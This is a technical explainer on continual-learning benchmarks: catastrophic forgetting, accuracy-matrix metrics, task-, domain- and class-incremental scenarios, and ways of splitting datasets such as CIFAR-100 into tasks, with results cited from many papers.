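# Designing continual-learning benchmarks: class-incremental, domain-incremental and generalised class-incremental scenarios

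## What a continual-learning benchmark consists of

Continual learning is the part of machine learning that deals with models whose training data arrive in stages. Each stage differs from the last, and the model should learn the new material without losing the old. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim as learning a series of contents one by one and then behaving "as if they were observed simultaneously". A continual-learning benchmark is a standard test of how close a training method comes to that aim. Its designers divide a dataset into an ordered series of stages, called tasks, train a model on one task at a time and measure along the way what the model can still do.

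Such tests exist because neural networks, trained in the ordinary way, do very badly on them.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network computes its answers using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training measures the network's error on some examples and shifts every weight slightly to reduce it. All the network's skills depend on the same weights, but once the data switch from task 1 to task 2, the shifts depend only on errors on task 2. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes this as movement through a space of possible weight settings, where training on task 2 moves the network from a point that suits task 1 to another that may be useless for it.

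Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that when a network learns a new task, the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that they do not. In French's account of the experiment, they trained a network on 17 sums involving the number one until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on 17 sums involving the number two. Within five trials on the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After ten trials it was 1%, and by the fifteenth the network got none right. In a comparable experiment with pairs of words, people's recall of the first set faded gradually, which is why the network's abrupt forgetting is called "catastrophic".

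The same network can learn both tasks if their examples arrive mixed together, as van de Ven and colleagues point out, so lack of room in the network does not explain the loss. Newer designs still forget. *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues, 2013) compared training methods for the deep networks of the time. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave the best balance between learning the new task and remembering the old one, but networks still forgot. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model of two million weights on four digit exercises in turn: addition, reversal, sorting, and addition modulo 1000. Its accuracy on each earlier exercise collapsed completely. The forgetting disappeared when they mixed examples of the old exercises,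 generated by the model itself, into the training on the new one.

Size does matter when a model is close to its capacity. The same researchers trained a model with six million weights on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which filled nearly all its capacity. They found that it could then improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English.

Companies usually avoid forgetting by retraining the whole model from scratch on old and new data together. This is expensive, and it requires that the old data still exist and that the company may still use them. Researchers who want a cheaper method need a way to test it, and they seldom wait for data to arrive in real stages. Instead, they turn an existing labelled dataset into a sequence of tasks. The designer then knows exactly what changed between one task and the next, and already has a test set with correct answers. Most importantly,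 anyone can train the same model on the whole dataset at once to see what it would have scored without the sequence.

### The parts of a benchmark

One widely used example is Split CIFAR-100. Its source dataset, CIFAR-100, contains small colour photographs of 100 kinds of object, with 500 training images and 100 test images of each. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) divided the classes into ten tasks of ten classes, in a random order that was redrawn for each of ten runs. The model trained on each task for 5,000 steps and never trained on the test images. The main score was accuracy on the test images after the last task, averaged over the ten tasks.

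Two further parts are rules about information. One concerns what the model is told and what it must answer, which is the business of the scenario. In the task-incremental version the model learns at test time which task an image comes from; in the domain-incremental version it does not, but every task uses the same labels; in the class-incremental version it must choose among all the classes of all the tasks. (A generalised class-incremental version lets classes return in random amounts.)

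The other rule concerns what the model may keep. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017), an early proposal for such tests, lets a model store earlier examples if researchers report the memory used. This condition is sensible because the same allowance can be a very different share of the training data on different benchmarks. In the 2022 comparison, Van de Ven and colleagues allowed 100 stored images per class. That is 1,000 of 60,000 images on Split MNIST, a smaller benchmark that divides the ten handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset into five pairs, but 10,000 of 50,000 on Split CIFAR-100. The numerical precision of the stored images also matters. In *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018), Hsu, Liu and colleagues fixed the memory in bytes, which could hold 1,100 digits at high precision or 4,400 at low precision. Storing 4,400 instead of 1,100 raised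 accuracy on class-incremental Split MNIST from 90.78% to 95.59%.

The store is called a replay buffer. Replay, the first of three families of method that later results refer to, mixes stored examples of past tasks, or imitations from a generative model, into training on the current task. Weight regularisation adds a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks, and stores no examples. Its best-known form is elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Distillation penalises differences between the model's outputs on some chosen inputs and those of a copy saved before the new task began.

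### The accuracy matrix and its summaries

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed the record from which most benchmarks now compute their scores. After each task, the researcher tests the model on every task in the sequence. With T tasks this gives a T-by-T matrix R, in which the entry $R_{i,j}$ is the test accuracy on task j after training on task i. Here is an invented one for three tasks, each with the same ten labels:

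| | Tested on task 1 | Tested on task 2 | Tested on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After training on task 2 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| After training on task 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.94 |

The diagonal holds the accuracy on each task just after the model trained on it. Entries below the diagonal are accuracies on earlier tasks, and entries above it are accuracies on tasks the model has not yet trained on.

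Average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

$$\text{Average accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{T,j}$$

In the example this is (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.94) / 3 = 0.68.

Forgetting, in the definition of Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, compares the final accuracy on each earlier task with the best the model had reached before:

$$\text{Forgetting} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{i<T} R_{i,j} - R_{T,j}\right)$$

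Task 1 peaked at 0.86 and ended at 0.50, a drop of 0.36. Task 2 dropped by 0.30. The mean drop is 0.33, and lower is better.

Backward transfer, from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, takes the diagonal as its starting point:

$$\text{Backward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\right)$$

Both earlier tasks ended 0.30 below their diagonal value, so backward transfer is −0.30. A positive value would mean that later training had improved the earlier skills. The two measures differ here because training on task 2 raised the task 1 score from 0.80 to 0.86 before task 3 undid the gain. Chaudhry and colleagues chose the maximum so that losing such a gain would count as forgetting.

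All three formulas are still used for current systems. They appear in *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, and *Can You Hear, Localize, and Segment Continually?* (2026), a benchmark that combines sound and video. The names vary more than the formulas. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022) uses "accuracy" for the mean of the diagonal and everything below it, and "backward transfer" for the plain mean of the entries below the diagonal. On the invented matrix, those definitions give 0.77 and 0.65, compared with 0.68 and −0.30 above. The survey by Wang and colleagues also lists average incremental accuracy, the mean of the average accuracies after each task, which here would be 0.79. A figure labelled only "accuracy" in a results table could be any of these accuracy measures.

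A benchmark needs more than one summary measure, because average accuracy and forgetting can each mislead on their own. In their 2024 chapter, van de Ven and colleagues compare a model that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second with one that has the opposite scores. Both average 50%, although one forgot the first task and the other failed to learn the second. Measuring only forgetting favours models that learn little, since a model that never learns a task has nothing to forget. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore also measure intransigence, which is the accuracy a model reaches on a task when it trains on all the data so far at once, minus the accuracy it reaches on that task when it trains in sequence.

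A fall in accuracy may also not be the same thing as forgetting. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) argues that the two differ, and defines forgetting as a loss of information that the learner had. Older evidence supports this view. French reports that networks which seemed to have lost everything could often relearn the first material very fast, although later work found cases where the loss went deeper. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019), a study of class-incremental methods, objects that the forgetting measure also counts simple confusion between similar classes. This problem is worst when the list of possible answers grows. In class-incremental Split MNIST, the model chooses between two digits after the first task and among ten after the last, so the same test images are harder to classify at the end, and some fall in accuracy is likely even if the model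 has lost nothing. The matrix also requires testing at task boundaries, so its values depend on where the designer draws them.

### Reference scores and the chance level

Whether 0.68 is a good average accuracy depends on three other numbers. The first is the chance level, the accuracy of blind guessing, which is 10% with ten possible answers and 1% with a hundred. The second is the lower reference, the model's accuracy after plain sequential training, in which it learns the tasks in order with no protection against forgetting. The third is the upper reference, the same model's accuracy after joint training on all the data at once. Van de Ven and colleagues measured both references in 2022 for two datasets in three scenarios.

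| Benchmark and scenario | Chance (%) | Plain sequential (%) | Joint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, task-incremental | 50 | 84.32 | 99.67 |
| Split MNIST, domain-incremental | 50 | 60.13 | 98.59 |
| Split MNIST, class-incremental | 10 | 19.89 | 98.17 |
| Split CIFAR-100, task-incremental | 10 | 61.43 | 78.78 |
| Split CIFAR-100, domain-incremental | 10 | 18.42 | 46.85 |
| Split CIFAR-100, class-incremental | 1 | 7.71 | 49.78 |

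An accuracy of 50% would be chance level in the first row and would match joint training in the last. Raw accuracy can also mislead when comparing methods. On Split CIFAR-100, replay from a generative model scored 71.40% in the task-incremental version, and replay from a buffer of real images scored 37.57% in the class-incremental one. However, the generative model closed only 57% of the gap between plain sequential and joint training, while the buffer closed 71%.

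A model can score above chance even after completely forgetting four tasks out of five. If it recognised the last two digits perfectly and got every earlier one wrong, it would score about 20%. The 19.89% in the third row could therefore reflect complete forgetting of the earlier tasks, even though it is almost double the chance level.

Neither reference score is fixed by the benchmark. Joint training is more a target than a strict upper limit. In task-incremental Split CIFAR-100, one replay method reached 79.14%, slightly above the joint score of 78.78%, though the gap is about the size of the statistical noise. The lower reference, plain sequential training, varies much more. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network on 20 tasks, each showing the MNIST digits rotated by a different angle. Plain sequential training reached an average accuracy of 0.53 with one pass through each task's data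 but only 0.43 with five, as backward transfer worsened from −0.08 to −0.40. On the same data in shuffled order, the extra passes raised accuracy from 0.83 to 0.89, so the gap between the references widened from 0.30 to 0.46. Hsu and colleagues trained for roughly 375 steps per task instead of 2,000, which may explain why they obtained 93.46% for plain sequential training on task-incremental Split MNIST, where the table above has 84.32%.

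The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, also matters. Hsu and colleagues found that plain sequential training scored 93.46% with Adam, a common default, and 98.06% with Adagrad, an older optimiser. EWC scored 97.70%, which is a clear improvement only over the Adam baseline. In the class-incremental version, the optimiser and EWC both made almost no difference. EWC scored 19.80%, compared with 19.71% for plain training with Adam and 97.53% for joint training.

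## Task identity: what the model is told and what it must predict

Hsu and colleagues obtained scores of 97.70% and 19.80% for EWC on two versions of Split MNIST that used the same images and the same order of digit pairs. The versions differed only in the information given with each test image and in what the model had to predict. Papers did not always state which version they had used. In *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2018) point to one paper that reported a large improvement over rival methods when only its own method was given the task identity, which is the task an example belongs to.

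*Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) proposed classifying experiments by whether the model receives the task identity at test time and, if not, whether it must infer that identity. Van de Ven and colleagues formally defined this classification in 2022.

### Three functions to learn

The definition splits every example into an input x, a task number c and a label y that has meaning only within its task. In Split MNIST with the digits paired in order (0/1, 2/3 and so on), an image of a 7 belongs to the fourth task. Its c is therefore 4 and its y is "second digit of the pair". A scenario is the form of the function f that the model must learn. If X stands for all inputs, C for the task numbers and Y for the within-task labels, the three forms are:

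$$\text{Task-incremental: } f: X \times C \to Y$$

$$\text{Domain-incremental: } f: X \to Y$$

$$\text{Class-incremental: } f: X \to C \times Y$$

The task number is part of the input in task-incremental learning and part of the answer in class-incremental learning. In domain-incremental learning it appears on neither side. The pair (4, second) is just another name for the digit 7, so a class-incremental network usually outputs the digit directly, without a separate step that names the task. For an image of a 7, the three versions of Split MNIST look like this:

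| Scenario | Question | Correct answer | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | This image comes from the 6/7 task. Is it a 6 or a 7? | 7 | 50% |
| Domain-incremental | Is this the first or the second digit of its pair? | Second | 50% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits is this? | 7 | 10% |

If the digits are paired in order, the domain-incremental question amounts to "even or odd?". In their experiments, van de Ven and colleagues paired the digits at random in each run, so the two answers usually stood for arbitrary groups of five digits. The supplement to their 2022 paper has a more natural example, in which the first task contains cats and chickens and the second contains dogs and ducks. The domain-incremental question is then "mammal or bird?", and the class-incremental question is "cat, chicken, dog or duck?".

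Whether two tasks contain the same classes depends on what the model must predict, so checking for shared classes is not enough to separate the domain- and class-incremental scenarios. For example, a 0 and a 2 belong to the same class if the model must predict whether a digit is even or odd, but to different classes if it must predict which digit it is.

Under this definition, a task-incremental benchmark with only one class per task would test nothing, because the task number identifies the class.

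All of this concerns only test time. A benchmark may supply task identities during training and withhold them at test time, as is usual in class-incremental learning. Practice varies for domain-incremental benchmarks, and van de Ven and colleagues recommend that researchers state whether they supply task identities during training.

*GDumb*, by Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, isolates the effect of telling the model an image's task at test time, because training is the same with and without that information. The method keeps a class-balanced sample of past images and, when a test comes, trains a new network from scratch on that sample. An optional mask then sets the probabilities of all classes outside the image's task to zero. With 4,400 stored images, the method scored 97.8% on Split MNIST without the mask (the class-incremental test) and 99.77% with it (the task-incremental test).

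### Permuted MNIST under three readings

Permuted MNIST shows that the same dataset can be used in all three scenarios. Every task contains all ten digits, and each task scrambles the pixels in its own fixed random pattern. Because the labels never change, the benchmark seems naturally domain-incremental, and researchers have mostly run it that way. But the supplement gives a question for each scenario and cites published examples of the two less usual ones. In the task-incremental version, the model is told which pattern was applied to an image and must name the digit. In the domain-incremental version, it must name the digit without being told the pattern. In the class-incremental version, it must name both the digit and the pattern, so ten patterns give 100 possible answers.

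Hsu and colleagues ran all three versions with ten patterns. Their replay buffer held about 4,000 images.

| Accuracy on Permuted MNIST (%) | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Plain sequential training (Adam) | 93.42 | 74.12 | 14.02 |
| EWC | 95.38 | 91.04 | 26.32 |
| Replay buffer | 96.67 | 95.19 | 96.25 |
| Joint training | 98.01 | 97.90 | 97.95 |

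Joint training did as well with 100 possible classes as with ten. For this network, the difficulty of class-incremental learning therefore comes mainly from learning the classes in sequence, not from having more of them to choose from.

The same experiments uncovered a piece of information that the two yes-or-no questions do not cover, namely the total number of classes. In the results above, the class-incremental network gained new output units only when new classes arrived. Hsu and colleagues then created all 100 units at the start and trained every one of them from the first task. EWC rose from 26.32% to 91.95%, and plain sequential training with Adagrad rose from 29.09% to 79.50%. On Split MNIST the same change made almost no difference: EWC scored 19.80% without it and 19.76% with it. A class-incremental score on Permuted MNIST is hard to interpret unless the paper states which arrangement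 it used. (Hsu and colleagues also object that random scrambling leaves the tasks almost unrelated to each other.)

Two things can change in one sequence, and each can follow its own scenario. In an example from the supplement, pairs of digits arrive one after another while their rotation angle also varies. If the model must choose among all ten digits and is not told the angle, the benchmark is class-incremental with respect to the digits and domain-incremental with respect to rotation. If the model is told the angle, the benchmark is task-incremental with respect to rotation. With three possible scenarios for each change, there are nine combinations.

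### Shared and separate output heads

Many papers describe the same distinctions in terms of the network's output head, the final layer that turns features into class scores. Maltoni and Lomonaco (2018), in *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios*, call an experiment "multi-task" if every task has a separate head, and "single-incremental-task" if one shared head covers all the classes so far. They compared the two on a six-task sequence made from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For every method they tried in both settings, average accuracy was more than 30% lower with the shared head.

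A network with separate heads needs the task identity at test time to select the head, but a network with a single head can use the task identity too. On Permuted MNIST, in the supplement, plain sequential training scored 78.88% with one head and no task identity, and 79.29% with separate heads. It scored 90.55% with a single head and a different random 60% of the hidden units switched off for each task. The last two networks were both doing task-incremental learning because they used the task identity, although only one had separate heads.

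Van de Ven and colleagues conclude that the head is part of the network's design, while the scenario depends on how the network is tested. Classifying benchmarks by head also produces some odd classifications. Maltoni and Lomonaco list Permuted MNIST as multi-task, although its tasks all share the same ten labels and most researchers run it without giving the model the task identity.

### Which methods survive a change of question

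Besides the two reference scores, van de Ven and colleagues (2022) tested a range of methods under all three scenarios, with similar networks and training. For Split CIFAR-100, they trained the network's early layers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of similar images with different classes, and then froze them.

The table below includes several methods that need explaining. Synaptic intelligence (SI) is related to EWC and estimates the importance of each weight during training. Learning without forgetting (LwF) uses distillation on images from the current task. Generative replay has two rows, one for generated images and one for generated versions of the network's internal features. Template methods learn a separate description of each class and choose the class whose description best fits the image. The generative classifier uses a small generative model as the description of each class, and iCaRL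 uses the average features of stored examples. "Separate networks" divides the available weights among the tasks and trains an independent network on each task.

| Accuracy (%) | MNIST, task | MNIST, domain | MNIST, class | CIFAR-100, task | CIFAR-100, domain | CIFAR-100, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | 84.32 | 60.13 | 19.89 | 61.43 | 18.42 | 7.71 |
| Separate networks | 99.57 | – | – | 76.83 | – | – |
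| EWC | 99.06 | 63.03 | 20.64 | 76.34 | 21.65 | 8.24 |
| SI | 99.20 | 66.94 | 21.20 | 74.84 | 22.58 | 8.10 |
| LwF | 99.60 | 71.18 | 21.89 | 78.59 | 29.45 | 25.57 |
| Generative replay, images | 99.50 | 95.57 | 90.35 | 71.40 | 20.52 | 9.67 |
| Generative replay, features | 99.61 | 97.26 | 94.41 | 79.14 | 30.26 | 25.81 |
| Replay buffer | 98.98 | 93.75 | 88.79 | 76.43 | 39.00 | 37.57 |
| iCaRL | – | – | 92.49 | – | – | 37.83 |
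| Generative classifier | – | – | 93.82 | – | – | 46.83 |
| Joint | 99.67 | 98.59 | 98.17 | 78.78 | 46.85 | 49.78 |

The performance of weight regularisation depends most on the scenario. In the task-incremental scenario, EWC closed 96% of the gap between plain sequential and joint training on Split MNIST and 86% on Split CIFAR-100. It closed 8% and 11% in the domain-incremental scenario, and about 1% on each dataset in the class-incremental one. Van de Ven and colleagues suspect that such methods preserve the network's ability to tell 0 from 1 and 2 from 3, but give it no way to learn to tell 1 from 2.

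Better tuning has greatly improved EWC's task-incremental accuracy on Split MNIST, but not its class-incremental accuracy. In 2018 van de Ven and Tolias reported a task-incremental score of 85.48%. They later found that a far stronger penalty worked much better, which accounts for most of the rise to 99.06%. Over the same period, EWC's class-incremental score rose only from 19.90% to 20.64%.

LwF closed 42% of the gap on class-incremental Split CIFAR-100 but 3% on Split MNIST. It uses current images as stand-ins for old ones, which works best when the inputs of different tasks have a similar structure, according to the 2024 chapter by van de Ven and colleagues. The scrambled images of Permuted MNIST lack this similarity, and LwF scored 62.21% on the domain-incremental version of that benchmark, compared with 78.88% for plain sequential training.

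The replay buffer closed at least 71% of the gap in all six columns, but storing images is not enough on its own. A-GEM stores the same number of images and uses them only to block weight changes that would increase the error on them. It reached 65.10% on class-incremental Split MNIST and 20.38% on Split CIFAR-100, and ordinary replay, a simpler method, beat it in every scenario.

Generative replay of whole images worked well on digits but almost failed on class-incremental Split CIFAR-100, where the images are more complex. The generative classifier came within three points of joint training on Split CIFAR-100, but it had a size advantage, since the methods with generative models used up to three times as many weights as the others.

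The task-incremental columns look easy, and Prabhu and colleagues object that a model in the real world would rarely receive the task identity. Van de Ven and colleagues reply that researchers have expected too little of task-incremental learning. In their example, a musician always knows which instrument they are playing, and the challenge is to use experience with the piano to learn the violin faster. Separate networks, one per task, cannot forget because training on one task never changes the weights used for another, so a shared network is worth having only if it performs better. On Split CIFAR-100, the separate networks scored 76.83%, ahead of EWC, SI and the replay buffer, and only LwF and generative replay of features beat them.

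#### Simple baselines

Hsu and colleagues had already found in 2018 that simple methods often performed as well as published ones. Their simplest regularisation method, L2, penalises changes to all weights equally, without estimating which ones matter. On Split MNIST it scored 98.18%, 66.00% and 22.52% in the task-, domain- and class-incremental versions. Online EWC, a variant of EWC whose computing requirements do not grow with the number of tasks, scored 98.04%, 57.33% and 19.77%.

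Their buffer of 1,100 digit images takes up the same space as the extra numbers that online EWC stores for every weight. With that buffer, accuracy was 95.16% in the domain-incremental scenario and 90.78% in the class-incremental one. Generative replay, a more elaborate method, reached 95.74% and 91.24%.

Task-incremental scores on Split MNIST are high partly because its sequence is short. Hsu and colleagues joined five datasets into a sequence of 78 tasks with two classes each and trained a small fully connected network on it. Plain training with Adam ended at 58.05% accuracy, not far above chance (50%). Adagrad reached 77.85% without tuning. Online EWC reached 82.06% with its best penalty strength and 54.61% to 61.06% with its worst, depending on the type of network.

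### Rival classifications

The three scenarios classify the test. Other schemes start from the data that arrive.

#### New instances, new classes, or both

*CORe50* (Lomonaco and Maltoni, 2017) introduced a dataset of video frames showing 50 household objects in 11 recording sessions with different backgrounds and lighting. It defined three kinds of sequence: "new instances" shows the same objects in new sessions, "new classes" adds objects the model has not seen, and "new instances and classes" mixes the two. In the mixed kind, old classes come back alongside new ones, which the basic form of the three scenarios leaves out. Maltoni and Lomonaco consider the mixed kind and new instances often closer to real applications than a stream of new classes alone.

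This scheme does not determine what the model is told at test time. *CVPR 2020 Continual Learning in Computer Vision Competition* (2020) describes a contest whose new-classes track on CORe50 supplied the task label during both training and testing, which makes the track task-incremental. Whether an object counts as a new class also depends on what the model must predict. CORe50's 50 objects fall into ten categories, such as cups and scissors. An unfamiliar cup is a new class if the model must identify the individual object, but only a new instance of a known class if it must name the category.

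A sequence labelled "new instances and classes" can also consist mostly of new instances. *Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning over Small Non-I.I.D. Batches* (2019) found that the original mixed sequence for CORe50 introduced almost all of its classes in the first 10 to 15 of its 79 batches, so the rest was close to a new-instances sequence. The paper's replacement spreads the first appearances of classes more evenly.

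CORe50 also raises the problem of which images to test on partway through a sequence, which the three scenarios leave open. In the new-classes sequence, the first batch contains ten objects. Testing on those ten alone fairly measures what the model has learned so far. Testing on all 50 keeps the test set constant, but after the first batch even a perfect learner could get only about 20% right, apart from lucky guesses. The paper considers a third option, in which the model may reject an image as belonging to no class it has learned.

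#### Labels and distributions

Hsu and colleagues independently arrived at nearly the same three categories, but defined them by what changes between tasks. In domain-incremental learning, the input distribution changes but the label distribution does not. In class-incremental learning, both change. In task-incremental learning, the tasks have separate output spaces, which may even be of different kinds, such as a choice among five classes followed by the prediction of a number. These definitions describe very different tasks more naturally than the three functions do. On a strict reading, though, a sequence with the same set of labels in every task would stop being domain-incremental if cats were common in one task and rare in the next, even though the model would still have to learn a function from X to Y.

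The survey by Wang and colleagues lists eight scenarios, based mainly on how the label sets overlap and when the task identity is available. One of them, blurred boundaries, covers tasks whose labels partly overlap. The survey also distinguishes information given in training from information given at test time. Its definition of task-incremental learning requires separate label sets, which excludes the task-incremental version of Permuted MNIST, where every task has the same ten digits. It lists online learning, where the model sees each example only once, as a separate scenario, although a designer could impose that limit on any of the others.

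#### Training without task boundaries

In task-free continual learning, the data change gradually and earlier tasks can return. In task-based learning, the opposite, training data arrive in separate blocks. In their 2024 chapter, van de Ven and colleagues warn against confusing task-based learning with task-incremental learning, in which the model receives the task identity at test time. Both task-free and task-based training can be combined with task-, domain- or class-incremental learning.

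To make room for gradual change, the 2022 paper separates the set of tasks from the schedule on which they appear. At step t of training, example number i comes from a mixture of the tasks:

$$e_t[i] \sim \sum_{c \in C} p_c^{t,i}\, D_c$$

Here $D_c$ is the data distribution of task c and $p_c^{t,i}$ is the probability that the example comes from it. In an ordinary benchmark, one of these probabilities is 1 at any given time and the rest are 0.

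The supplement tests this idea on a version of Split MNIST in which each digit pair fades into the next and the first pair returns at the end. Plain sequential training scored 97.21% in the task-incremental version, 74.77% in the domain-incremental one and 43.06% in the class-incremental one. The class-incremental score would fit a network that still recognised two of the five pairs, the returning one and the one just before it. In the same scenario, a version of SI adapted to run without task boundaries did no better, at 42.72%, while a replay buffer of 1,000 images reached 93.94%. The methods ranked much the same in each scenario as they did with sharp boundaries.

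Prabhu and colleagues propose dropping more of the usual assumptions. In their formulation, an example of any class, old or new, may arrive at any time, and the total number of classes is unknown. A test image may belong to none of the classes learned so far, in which case the model should answer "none of these", which is not an option in the three scenarios. They also point out that the standard measure of forgetting assumes separate tasks and does not work when classes mix across task boundaries.

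## Dividing a labelled dataset into tasks

A scenario specifies what the model must predict, but not which classes arrive together or how many arrive at a time. For this, most class-incremental benchmarks use a procedure from *iCaRL* (2016), the paper that introduced the template method of that name. Researchers had no agreed protocol at the time.

### Splitting CIFAR-100 step by step

An equal split of CIFAR-100, with its 50,000 training images and 100 classes, into ten tasks takes four steps.

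1. Shuffle the list of 100 classes. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Incremental Learning*, a survey with tests of 17 methods, use the order that the software library NumPy produces from the random seed 1993, so that others can reproduce it.
2. Cut the shuffled list into consecutive groups of ten classes.
3. Give each task all the training images of its classes, which makes 5,000 images per task.
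4. After each task, test the model on the test images of every class so far. That is 1,000 images after the first task and 10,000 after the last.

In a common variant, the first task contains 50 classes and the other 50 are split into smaller tasks, for example ten tasks of five classes. Papers label these splits differently. Zhou and colleagues write "Base50 Inc5" for this variant and "Base0 Inc10" for ten equal tasks. *Class-incremental learning* (Masana, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses "50/11" and "10/10", where the second number is the number of tasks. A "10-step" benchmark can therefore have ten or eleven tasks.

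| Split of CIFAR-100 | Tasks | Images in first task | Images in each later task | Pairs of classes that share a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 classes per task | 2 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 49% |
| 10 classes per task | 10 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 9% |
| 2 classes per task | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 50 classes, then 5 per task | 11 | 25,000 | 2,500 | 27% |
| 40 classes, then 3 per task | 21 | 20,000 | 1,500 | 17% |

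The last column matters in class-incremental learning because a model without stored images is trained directly to tell two classes apart only if both are in the same task.

### What a large first task changes

When the first task contains half the classes, the model trains on 25,000 varied images before the small tasks begin. By then its feature extractor, meaning all the layers before the output head, is already useful for classes it has not been trained on. Magistri, Trinci and colleagues (2025) measured this on CIFAR-100 in *EFC++*. They trained networks on 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 classes, froze the feature extractor and fitted a new output head on all 100 classes. The network that started with ten classes fell furthest short of joint training. They call a benchmark with a large first task a "warm start" and one with equal tasks a "cold start".

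A warm start also makes it easier to score well without learning anything after the first task. A model that reaches 80% on its first task, never forgets it and never learns anything else would finish with 40% on all 100 classes after a warm start with 50 classes, but 8% after a cold start with ten. Its average incremental accuracy would be 55.9% and 23.4% respectively, counting the score after the first task, as is usual. *End-to-End Incremental Learning* (2018) excludes that score because the first task involves no incremental learning, which would lower the averages to 53.5% and 17.1%.

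Magistri and colleagues tested ten methods that store no images. They ran each method on both kinds of split, with the same network and five random class orders. The table gives final accuracy for six of them. SSRE uses distillation to keep the features stable and stores an average feature vector for each old class. FeCAM freezes the feature extractor after the first task and describes each class by the mean and spread of its features. R-DFCIL replays artificial images of old classes. EFC++, Magistri and colleagues' own method, penalises only the feature changes that matter most to old classes.

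| Final accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) | 50 classes, then ten tasks of 5 | Ten tasks of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| LwF | 20.73 | 32.80 |
| EWC | 21.08 | 31.17 |
| R-DFCIL | 52.24 | 42.14 |
| SSRE | 57.48 | 30.40 |
| FeCAM | 62.13 | 37.63 |
| EFC++ | 62.15 | 47.52 |

SSRE scored 37 points higher than LwF on the warm start but two points lower on the cold start. FeCAM tied with EFC++ on the warm start, although FeCAM's feature extractor learned nothing after the first task. On the cold start, FeCAM scored ten points lower than EFC++.

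Methods that keep training the feature extractor may still change it very little. Kim and Han (2023), in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, studied this on ImageNet-1K, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. The first task had 500 classes, the next five had 100 each, and the methods could store 20 images of each old class. After every task, Kim and Han froze the feature extractor and fitted a new output head on the whole dataset, so that accuracy depended only on the features. For five of the eight methods, this accuracy hardly changed between the first task and the last. A network trained jointly on all the classes so far improved almost linearly. Only DER, which adds a new feature extractor for each task, also kept improving.

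Masana and colleagues therefore recommend a third reference score for benchmarks with a strong first task, obtained by freezing everything except the output head once that task ends. On ten equal tasks this baseline scored 5.3%, or 14.4% when they also protected the output weights of old classes. It did far better when the first task had 50 classes. *A Model or 603 Exemplars* (2022) similarly finds that freezing a network's early layers helps if the first task has many classes and hurts if it has few.

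Current papers still use both splits. *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (2025) and *Restoring Forgotten Knowledge in Non-Exemplar Class Incremental Learning through Test-Time Semantic Evolution* (2025) both report results on each. The second paper uses different baselines for each split because the strongest published methods differ.

### Number and size of tasks

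The *iCaRL* protocol allowed 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 classes per task on CIFAR-100. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, reviewed widely used benchmarks and found that researchers still run Split CIFAR-100 with 2 to 50 classes per task.

Smaller tasks usually make the benchmark harder because the model goes through more rounds of training after learning the first classes. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, all 17 methods had lower final accuracy with five classes per task than with ten. LwF fell from 23.25% to 12.60%, iCaRL from 49.52% to 45.12%, and a plain replay buffer from 41.01% to 38.69%.

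Using more steps can also widen the gaps between methods. In *PODNet*, Douillard, Cord and colleagues (2020) began with 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and added the rest in 5, 10, 25 or 50 steps. Their method, which uses distillation on the network's intermediate layers, beat the best rival by 0.82 points with five steps of ten classes and by 12.10 points with 50 steps of one class.

The number of tasks matters less for some methods that start from a pretrained model. *Detachedly Learn a Classifier for Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) trains only a classifier on top of such a model. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was nearly the same with 5, 10 and 20 tasks and dropped clearly only at 50, while the accuracy of two replay methods fell sharply as the number of tasks grew. In *Bi-CRCL* (2026), which continually trains a pretrained model on medical images, going from four tasks to eight made only a marginal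 difference. Masana and colleagues exclude tasks with a single class because several methods cannot run on them without changes. The accuracy of some methods for pretrained models also collapses on such tasks.

The effect of task size depends on how the replay buffer is limited. With ten classes per task, a buffer fixed at 2,000 images can hold 200 images of each class after the first task but only 20 after the tenth. A buffer that holds 20 images per class reaches the same size after ten tasks but is much smaller early on. Masana and colleagues tried both with plain sequential training. The fixed buffer gave 61.7% accuracy after three tasks and 37.9% after ten, while the growing one gave 46.0% and 34.6%. Part of the decline along a sequence can thus come from the fixed buffer holding fewer images of each class.

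### Which classes go together

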